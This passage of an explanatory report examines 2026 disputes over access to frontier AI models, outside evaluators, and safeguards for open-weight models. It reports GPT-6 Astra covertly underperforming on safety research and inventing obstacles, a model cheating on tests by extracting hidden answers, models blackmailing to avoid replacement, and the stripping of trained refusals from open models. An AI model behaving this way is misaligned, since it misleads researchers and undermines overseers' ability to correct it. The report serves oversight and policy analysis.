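Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The company acknowledged that the filter wrongly flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Flagged requests go to the older Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Users therefore got back a somewhat less useful model, even though Anthropic believed the behaviour it now blocked had been harmless.

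The government's influence extended beyond Anthropic. Earlier in June, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government their leading models before release. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not take part. On 26 June, OpenAI said it had limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. A company that wanted to replace Fable 5 with OpenAI's newest model would probably have had to wait for that too.

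### What users did in the meantime

Most customers could fall back on Opus 4.8, because the order covered only the two new models. Some Glasswing members also kept Mythos Preview, the version from April. The network equipment maker Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos confirmed that they still had it, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost the access it was due to receive. Defenders' access depended on Anthropic's judgement as well as the government's order, and it was unclear how Anthropic decided who could keep the preview.

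Other users turned to open-weight models. The programming tool company Kilo reported in *You Don't Have to Use Fable and Mythos* that MiniMax M3 had become the third most popular model among its users on OpenRouter since the suspension. Kilo sells access to such models, so it had an interest in promoting them. Its ranking also does not show how many people switched from Fable 5.

By 14 June, more than 80 security leaders had signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. Nearly 150 had signed by 16 June, when Axios published *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories included people from Google, Nvidia and Adobe. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who organised the letter, feared that American developers would stop building models that could do defensive research.

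The harm from the suspension is hard to measure. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, said in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) that the suspension would cut short companies' early experiments with Mythos. If it delayed a team's discovery of a flaw from June to July, the delay mattered only if an attacker used the flaw in between, and the team might never know whether one had.

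### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The government had restricted Anthropic's models earlier in the year for a different reason. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, told his staff to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. Anthropic's terms ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, and on 26 February the company refused to drop these limits. Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk on 3 March, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). Defence contractors also had to stop using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

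The Pentagon had made two designations under different laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck one down. She ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights and noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking to work with the company it called a risk, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, so restrictions on Claude remained. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to treat continued use of Claude as a security risk.

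The Pentagon objected partly to a company deciding alone what its customers may do with a model, as Konwinski did in the complaint about Fable 5. Contractors had no part in the dispute but still had to give up Claude for military work. A contractor that had chosen Claude for its limits on surveillance would have lost the model because of those limits.

### What nobody can withdraw

On the day of the June order, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2.7 Code. If the US government had later ordered this model withdrawn, security teams and criminals who had already downloaded it could have kept using it.

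Recalling a closed model such as Fable 5 protects people only from things that attackers cannot do with the models still available. If Anthropic's tests were right, those models could also produce the behaviour in Amazon's report. A recall could do more to protect people from Mythos 5 without its safeguards, because it could find and exploit flaws better than any other model at the time.

A government can still forbid people to use a model they have downloaded. The Pentagon could, for example, tell contractors to delete one. Law-abiding defenders would probably obey, but attackers would ignore the order, so banning an open-weight model could take it away only from defenders.

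Other countries have a further reason to want models that nobody can switch off remotely. Dean Ball told Interconnects in March that foreign officials already feared an American president might disable the closed models their public services relied on. After the June order, some European lawmakers called American control over access a "kill switch", according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

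### Comparing fallback arrangements

The table applies the three questions about dependence to a hospital or security team with one closed provider, two closed providers, or a self-hosted fallback.

| Arrangement | Could a substitute do the work? | How quickly? | Could it fail for the same reason? | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One closed provider | Perhaps an older model from the same provider, as Opus 4.8 did in June | Quickly, if the customer's software can change models | Yes. A ban or a company-wide outage could remove both. | One contract |
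| Two closed providers | Often, but both may refuse the same security work | Quickly, if the customer has tested both | Sometimes. One government could restrict both. | A second contract, more testing and a second company handling the data |
| A closed provider and a self-hosted open model | Much routine work, but perhaps not the hardest tasks | Quickly if it is already running, but perhaps weeks if not | Less often, though the customer's own equipment can fail | Computers, skilled staff, regular testing and responsibility for safeguards |

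A hospital that uses AI only to draft letters may be fine with one provider, because staff can write the letters for a few weeks. If the hospital uses a model to help read scans, a second provider would cover most outages and retirements, but the hospital could not safely switch without preparation. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advises companies to check whether a replacement model needs a new review of data handling, testing or industry rules. It also advises them to find every tool that calls the suspended model, since some products do so in the background.

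For a security team, a second closed provider may help less, since it may refuse the same work. A self-hosted model avoids this problem, but the team has to pay for it all year to have it ready for the few weeks when it is needed.

A rough calculation can show whether that is worth the money. Suppose a security team expects a 10% chance each year of losing its main model for 18 days. On average it will lose 0.1 × 18, or 1.8 days a year. If each lost day costs $50,000 and a self-hosted model can do 60% of the work, the fallback saves an average of

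1.8 × 0.6 × $50,000 = $54,000 a year.

This might pay for a modest server, but probably not for a full-time engineer to run it. A hospital that loses only $2,000 a day would save $2,160 a year, so it would do better to open an account with a second provider and test it occasionally.

An average can understate the value of a fallback for a security team, because a single serious break-in during those 18 days might cost millions. The withdrawal could also come at a worse time than if it were random, because a government is most likely to withdraw a model for its hacking ability when it thinks attackers are about to use such models, which is when defenders need one most.

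## Who can test and study the models

In June 2026, outsiders had no good way to check the severity of the jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline. Amazon, the government and Anthropic each had a stake in the answer, and the outside expert who read Amazon's report did so because Anthropic showed it to her. Many disputes about closed models have this problem. Anyone with an account can send inputs and read outputs, but researchers need the developer's permission to look more closely, and the developer often has a say in what they may publish.

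### What each level of access can establish

Grey-box access falls between black-box and white-box access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes what evaluators can do at each level.

A researcher with black-box access may still get more than an ordinary customer. The developer can turn off its filters, supply a version of the model that wasn't trained to refuse, or show the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before it answers. This can be enough to prove that a model has a capability, since that takes only one clear demonstration, but it can rarely prove that a model lacks one.

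METR, the non-profit evaluator that published the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, ran into this limit in June. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 through an API on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve. The results gave METR a lower bound on the model's abilities, but it would have needed harder tasks to find an upper bound. METR judged the model roughly in line with the existing trend, partly because of information that Anthropic chose to share.

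Tests for harmful behaviour have a similar limit. Suppose a researcher tries n randomly chosen requests and the model handles all of them safely. The highest failure rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is the value of p for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or roughly p = 3/n.

A model that has answered 1,000 requests safely might still fail on 0.3% of such requests. At a million requests a day, that would be 3,000 daily failures. Attackers also don't choose their requests at random, so they may succeed more often than this.

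Even generous black-box access can leave a result unclear. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided the raw chain of thought and a version of the model without the usual safeguards. METR tried to estimate the length of task the model could complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. The model cheated often, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Leaving out those attempts gave 71 hours, with a plausible range of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures reliable.

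Grey-box access gives a partial view of the model's inner workings. The researcher may see the probability that the model assigns to each possible next token, or the scores that a filter gives to a request, and may be able to fine-tune the model. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. A researcher who asks 1,000 times has a 90% chance of never seeing it, but one who can see the probabilities can calculate the 1 in 10,000 figure directly by multiplying the probabilities of each token in that answer. This only works for answers the researcher thinks of checking.

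British and American government testers have had grey-box access to safeguards. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the testers several versions of their filters, the filters' scores and lists of known weaknesses. The scores show how close a blocked request came to getting through, which makes it easier to find one that does.

With white-box access, a researcher can follow all of the model's internal activity, change it, and retrain the model in any way. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Zora Che, Stephen Casper and colleagues attacked open-weight models both by rewording requests and by altering the models themselves. The success of attacks that altered the models helped predict how well new wordings would work, and usually gave a cautious estimate. A tester who can't get a dangerous answer even by altering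 the model therefore has better reason to think that no wording will produce one.

Researchers have done most white-box work on open-weight models. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluators who had tried white-box methods on a closed model. Developers worry that token probabilities could reveal a model's size and design, and that deeper access could help someone reconstruct parts of the weights. They can reduce these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers and letting researchers use the inspection tools remotely.

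### How much access evaluators should get

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but does not say exactly what that means. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, which also cover the information evaluators get about the model and the time they have to test it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information and time | When it might be suitable |
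|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with the chain of thought, a version without refusals and the option to turn filters off | Basic facts about training and safeguards, and at least 20 working days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Also fine-tuning, token probabilities and filter scores | Also details of how the company ran its own tests, and at least 20 working days | Models that are much more capable than the last |
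| AL3 | Also full access to internal activity, and any kind of retraining | Also full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data, and more than 20 working days | Very large advances, or when the decision to release depends on the result |

They think companies could already offer AL2 without much risk. But testing periods have often been shorter than even AL1 allows. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week with each model, long enough to run existing tests but usually too short to design new ones.

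More of one kind of access can't always make up for less of another. For example, a model may have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. An evaluator with only black-box access would probably miss it, even with full information about the training data, because the trigger could be almost any string of text.

For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), Bucknall and Trager reviewed earlier studies and interviewed AI researchers about the access they needed. They found that limited access often held research back, but that the access required varied greatly between research areas. They recommend a research API through which approved outsiders could do more than ordinary customers without downloading the weights.

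Such an API would also have to keep old models available, because other scientists can't repeat an experiment once the provider has retired the model.

### Contract terms and legal protection

Researchers can do a lot with an ordinary account, but testing a model's safeguards often breaks the provider's terms of service. Providers typically forbid attempts to bypass safeguards because they want to stop attackers. A researcher looking for jailbreaks sends the same kind of requests as an attacker, so the provider may ban the account or, in principle, sue. In 2023 and 2024 the image company Midjourney repeatedly banned the artist Reid Southen, who was showing that its model could reproduce frames from films.

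In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues asked AI companies to promise not to sue people or ban their accounts for research done in good faith and under the company's rules for reporting flaws. They called the first protection a legal safe harbour and the second a technical safe harbour. They argued that the fear of lawsuits and bans discourages useful research, and that companies' own programmes for researchers are a poor substitute for these protections because the company chooses who takes part. Since attackers might pose as researchers, they suggested that a university or another independent body could check who qualifies, and that banned researchers could appeal.

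American law gives researchers only partial protection. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring computer hacking charges over good-faith security research, but this doesn't stop a company from suing or closing a researcher's account. Researchers asked for an exemption from the copyright rule against bypassing digital locks so that they could test AI models for bias and other harms. The US Copyright Office recommended against it in 2024, largely because it thought the obstacles came from companies' control over their platforms, which the exemption would not have changed.

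That reasoning supports asking companies to promise protection voluntarily, or requiring it by law. A safe harbour would help most with independent black-box research. It would not let anyone see the model's internal activity, and filters might still block much of a protected researcher's experiment. People who test a downloaded model on their own computers do not risk losing an account.

### METR's work inside Anthropic

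Until 2026, outside evaluators usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. They would have missed the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during OpenAI's own testing. Apollo Research, an evaluation group that studies whether models work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that evaluators need to work inside the companies with the same access as employees. It points out that safety also depends on how a company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which nobody can learn by sending the model questions. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would.

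In September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving evaluators such access, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. On 15 October the company announced that METR had begun work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. Under the terms in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR publishes its own findings, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto a report. The company says some information would help attackers or competitors if made public, so evaluators should see it and tell the public what they conclude.

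METR had already been reviewing the risk reports in which Anthropic explains why it considers its models safe enough. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of the February report's section on automated research. The second version took into account changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public text.

A later review, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 20 October, was more critical. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. METR's best guess was that this was true, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident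 that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. METR had access to the full version of the report, and examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made it think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Without that access, METR would probably have reached a more favourable view.

The next assessment, in November, shows the value and limits of this arrangement. METR tried to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's model development. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took METR over eleven weeks, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and about fifteen interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, although it would not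 have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with what the company had written privately. In August Anthropic announced that AI was speeding up its research, but by less than a factor of two. The unpublished version of its report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and that the company thought a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was not exactly false, but the private one would have given readers a different impression.

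Readers of METR's report could not check most of its reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, because publishing it might help other AI developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions and disclose that redactions had affected them, and it listed the important kinds of evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much is missing but have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

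Redactions had mattered much less a few months earlier. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models for a joint study. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text. The two studies had different subjects, and the speed of a company's research is an especially valuable secret. But the public also has good reason to want evidence about that speed, because faster research leaves less time to make each new model safe.

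### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September, Sam Altman also promised evaluators "employee-like access". The programme OpenAI announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* is more limited. It involves four organisations, each with its own subject. The table compares their terms with those of METR's team at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits on what the public learns |
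|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | The company's risk reports and the risks from its models and research | Anthropic can require narrow redactions. |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine oversight, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI can request redactions, and information from staff needs its confirmation or independent proof. |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. |
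| Transluce, at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Internal activity of models during training | Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings. |

Reinforcement learning, in the third row, is training that rewards a model for doing well at tasks. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. Its assignment seems to be the kind of white-box work on a closed model that outsiders had not tried before January. But in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the assignment looks more like contract work for OpenAI than an independent assessment.

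The other evaluators have more independence. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is studying. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI and can explain publicly how the company's limits affect its work. OpenAI can't ask the team to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, takes no payment for the pilot, which was due to last six weeks from early December. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refuses. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete findings, including those the public can't see. Transluce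 says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models leaves a serious gap. The research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was internal-only. If Transluce found a similar problem in another such model, it could tell OpenAI's board but not the companies the model might attack.

OpenAI also wants time to act on findings before they become public, which is one of the principles it published in September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A short delay makes sense for a flaw that attackers could use, as it does for ordinary software. It is harder to justify for a finding about how well the company manages its risks, because publishing that does not help attackers in the same way.

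Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) were most concerned about contact with employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to staff, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. Von Arx argued that talking to staff helps evaluators find things they did not know to look for. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

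### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

A dispute over contact with evaluators had already broken out at OpenAI. On 9 October the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026). Korbak said he was told that the problem was the manner of communicating with the evaluator METR, and that he replied that talking to METR was the job.

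OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Outsiders can't settle the matter, because only the company and its former employees have seen the internal messages and rules that make up the evidence. A company may have good reason to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, even if the person shared them with a trusted evaluator. But whatever the reason for them, the dismissals could discourage other staff from talking to evaluators, and an approved list of contacts is of little use if the people on it are afraid to say anything awkward. The three researchers wrote that they feared the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety inside the company.

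### How independent the evaluators are

Some critics think no evaluator in this position can hold a company to account. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic could take away any authority it has, and it is too close to the industry. Gyges quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

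METR accepts free use of models but no payment for its assessments. After testing GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR warned that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR said that OpenAI had not used this right to change METR's conclusions, but that the public should not treat the test as formal oversight.

METR's criticism of Anthropic in October and November makes it hard to believe that friendship has silenced it. Gyges's argument about authority is stronger. A bank supervisor has the legal power to order a bank to change what it does. METR can only publish and hope that customers, investors or governments respond, and each company can decide not to invite it back. This is one reason some people want the law to require outside audits.

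### When the research assistant is a closed model

Safety researchers also use closed models to write code, run experiments and judge the results. In November OpenAI found that one of its leading models did this work worse when the subject was safety.

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) describes how staff noticed GPT-6 Astra abandoning solutions that worked and inventing obstacles. To test this, the company gave the model matched coding tasks, some framed as safety research and others as research to make models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the other, and it did not disclose that it was holding back. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, showed almost no difference between the two.

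The drop was associated with Astra's ethical doubts. Some of the tasks, for example, involved teaching models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI thinks it would arguably have been right for Astra to openly refuse many of them. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but the company did not find the exact cause. Its monitoring systems mostly missed the behaviour.

Poor work by a model can do more damage than a refusal if it goes unnoticed, because the researcher may blame the idea instead of the model. Suppose a safety technique works, and each attempt by the model to build it has an independent 16% chance of success. A researcher who tries up to 14 times before giving up has a 9% chance (0.84 to the 14th power) of wrongly abandoning the technique. If the chance of success per attempt is 10%, that figure rises to 23%. If many laboratories relied on the same model, they might all abandon the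 same good ideas.

An outside researcher with black-box access could have found the gap by sending the same pairs of tasks through an API. But tracing how it grew during training required earlier versions of the model, which OpenAI had but its customers did not. Researchers who rely on a closed model can take precautions such as describing a task in neutral terms, including a few tasks they already know to be solvable, and repeating important work with another developer's model.

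Providers' deliberate restrictions can also hinder outside research. In 2026, some outside safety researchers complained that Fable 5's safeguards blocked legitimate work, including experiments on tiny models that pose no danger. The blocks were at least visible, so the researchers knew to use something else.

An open-weight assistant avoids some of these problems. The researcher can keep the same version throughout the project and can examine its internal activity for signs that it is holding back. But it may still hold back, and it may be less capable than the best closed model for difficult research.

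### Open weights as a research subject

Researchers can study an open-weight model without negotiating with its developer. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists past evaluations of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as partnerships, and three evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen models in 2025 as having "no company involvement". Researchers who download a model can use every white-box method, publish all their evidence and let others repeat the work. But they usually can't see the training data, and they learn nothing about how the developer uses its unreleased models, which is what the embedded evaluators are there to find out.

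Whether this is enough depends partly on how much safety research needs the most advanced models. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic argued that safety researchers have to work on "frontier" systems, and gave this as a major reason for its existence. Critics reply that companies use this argument to justify building ever more powerful models.

A 2026 analysis tested the claim against 521 safety papers and blog posts published between 2019 and 2025 and listed in three annual reviews of the field. GPT-5.6 Sol read each one and scored from 1 to 4 how far its main result depended on advanced models. It could score 477 of them.

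| Score | Meaning | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The result did not depend on testing any AI model. | 12.4% |
| 2 | Weaker or older models were enough. | 52.0% |
| 3 | Advanced models strengthened a result that weaker ones also showed. | 32.9% |
| 4 | Only a frontier model could show the result. | 2.7% |

The share of papers that depended on frontier models fell from 6.5% in 2023 to 1.9% in 2025. It was higher among the most cited papers (7.3%) and those with an author at a leading AI company (6.1%). Nearly 87% of interpretability papers scored 1 or 2. The largest share of 4s, 8.9%, was in research on controlling and monitoring untrustworthy models, where testing a monitor requires a model capable of evading it.

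These figures are rough, because only 13 papers scored 4 in total and the 1.9% for 2025 represents about five papers. A person checked only ten of the model's scores. Five matched, and the other five were off by one point. None of the ten was a 4, so the reliability of that score is unknown. The author also reran 100 papers with instructions that leaned towards each side of the debate, and the share of 4s stayed between 0% and 5%.

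A larger problem is that the analysis could count only published research, so it missed unpublished work inside the companies. If outsiders can't get access to the most advanced models, they will choose questions they can answer without them, and papers that needed access will never appear. The results therefore show that researchers can do a great deal of useful work without frontier models, but not that the remaining questions are unimportant. The Astra study, for example, would probably have scored 4.

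Weaker models are also not always open. Of the 330 papers that could be classified in the analysis, 26% used only open-weight models and 64% used both open and closed models. Among the most cited papers, 72% used both. Many researchers apparently want an open model whose internals they can study and a closed model on which to check the result.

### Whether results on open models apply to closed ones

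Some results from open models do carry over to closed ones, as the attack strings from Vicuna and Llama 2 did. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic put models in a fictional office where they could avoid replacement by blackmailing someone. Closed models resorted to blackmail, and so did the open-weight DeepSeek-R1, in 79% of trials of the main scenario. An outsider could have discovered this behaviour without access to any closed model.

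The opposite inference, that a closed model lacks a fault because an open-weight model does not show it, is much riskier because companies train their models differently. Even two models from one company can differ. GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra behaved differently when they worked on safety research, and a researcher who had studied only Sol would have concluded that there was nothing to worry about.

Open models have become better stand-ins for closed ones because the best are now only about three months behind in general ability. Researchers no longer have to study systems that are years out of date. But two models with similar test scores may have different faults, especially faults that come from a particular company's training.

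Methods probably transfer from open to closed models better than measurements do. Researchers can use open-weight models to develop a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity and estimates whether the model is deliberately underperforming. They can then publish the probe for others to try on many open models. To find out whether it works on Astra, somebody would have to retrain it on Astra's internal activity, which only OpenAI can allow.

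## What publishing the weights removes, and whether safeguards can be built into them

Anyone who downloads a model, whether a researcher or a criminal, can examine and alter it without asking permission. When the Chinese company Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it said its protections included screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training the model to reject malicious tasks, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Zhipu published the weights after holding them back for two weeks to test and strengthen these controls, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported.

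Vonk (2026) notes in *Open weights, no brakes* that the only safeguard in the downloaded GLM-5.3 was the refusals trained into it, and that altered versions of the model were online within days.

### Which safeguards survive

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes 16 unsolved problems in making open-weight models safer. Many of these problems arise because the usual safeguards work only when users access the model through a provider.

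| Safeguard | What happens to it once anyone can download the weights |
|---|---|
| Filters on requests and answers | They work only where the person running the model chooses to use them. |
| Monitoring for misuse | The developer can't see what people do on their own machines. |
| Account bans | There is no account to ban, except at a hosting company. |
| Patches | The developer can offer a corrected version, but users can keep the old one. |
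| Recall | Websites can delete the files, but existing copies keep working. |
| Trained refusals | They come with the weights and last until someone removes them. |
| Gaps in the model's knowledge | They also come with the weights, and last until someone teaches the model what is missing or gives it the information with a request. |

In April 2025 outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's closed models, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done this for people who had already downloaded gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it published that August. According to Casper and colleagues, people were downloading that model more than three million times a month.

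Filters can still help honest operators. A hospital that runs an open model for its patients has good reason to add a filter, and developers can publish one along with the model. The filter protects patients from harmful answers that neither they nor the hospital wanted, but it doesn't stop a user who wants such answers and controls the computer running the model.

Developers of closed models rely on several imperfect safeguards at once. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, compares them to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another. Suppose that trained refusals stop 90% of harmful requests, filters stop 90% of those that get past the refusals, and monitoring stops half of the rest in time. The share that succeeds is

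0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 1 in 200.

Publishing the weights removes the filters and the monitoring, leaving only the model's refusals, so 1 in 10 harmful requests succeeds. If someone then removes the refusals, all of them succeed. The real increase would probably be smaller than 200-fold, because safeguards tend to miss the same requests, but the refusals alone would still have to stop what all three safeguards stopped before.

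Casper and colleagues found thousands of open-weight text models that someone had fine-tuned to disable their safeguards. They also report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

Altered copies can endanger honest users too. Several people may modify an open-weight model before it reaches a company that uses it, and any of them could add a backdoor. If the model later causes harm, it may be hard to work out who was responsible. A closed model usually has a shorter and better documented history.

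### How GLM-5.3 performed

The best-documented recent case is GLM-5.3, because three organisations tested it within about six weeks. The first study, on 17 September, came from CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models. Anthropic published one on 29 September, and the security firm Irregular followed in late October.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), compares GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to Project Glasswing in April. One of the tests was ExploitBench, in which a model must turn a known flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, into a complete working attack. CAISI also used ExploitBench, along with ExploitGym, the set of problems that OpenAI's agents were working on when they broke into Hugging Face. Irregular built 13 scenarios from real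 incidents, in which the model had to complete several stages of an attack on a simulated network.

| Tester | Test | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ExploitBench, complete attacks only | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview, 56 of 410 |
| Anthropic | Taking full control of open source programs, 100 tasks | 4% | Mythos Preview, 6%; Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, 0% |
| CAISI | ExploitBench, with partial credit | 61.1% | Best US result, 100% |
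| CAISI | ExploitGym | 9.4% | Best US result, 44.4% |
| Irregular | Attacks in several stages, 13 scenarios | 3 completed at least once | Irregular's best result for an open-weight model |

The gap between 50 and 56 successes could be due to chance. If the 410 attempts were independent, the results are consistent with both models having the same true success rate, but also with Mythos Preview's rate being six percentage points higher than GLM-5.3's. If several attempts used the same flaw, the uncertainty is larger.

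CAISI's results seem to contradict Anthropic's, since CAISI found GLM-5.3 far behind the best American models. Part of the difference comes from the choice of rival. Anthropic used a model from April, while CAISI compared GLM-5.3 with the best US results. CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind on a combined measure, which is roughly the time between the announcements of Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. That is at the short end of the four to seven months that Britain's AI Security Institute measured for two earlier open models in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

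Vonk explains that the two organisations also scored ExploitBench differently. Anthropic counted every attempt, while CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task and gave credit for partial success. A model with an independent 12% chance of success on each attempt has a 32% chance of at least one success in three. Taking the best of three attempts could therefore, on its own, account for a good part of the gap between Anthropic's 12% and CAISI's 61%.

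Irregular's result needs a different caution, because GLM-5.3 used memorised code in a separate set of tests. The firm hid flaws in open source code and asked the model to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, though in some it only supported a finding the model had already made. A model that remembers the original code can spot a flaw by comparison, which won't work on a company's private software. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced memorised code even when Irregular told it not to. Irregular has seen closed models use memorised code too, so this doesn't explain why GLM-5.3 did better than other open models.

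The three studies are all consistent with GLM-5.3 having been the strongest open-weight model for hacking at the time. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to a Japanese news report, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

### How well its refusals held

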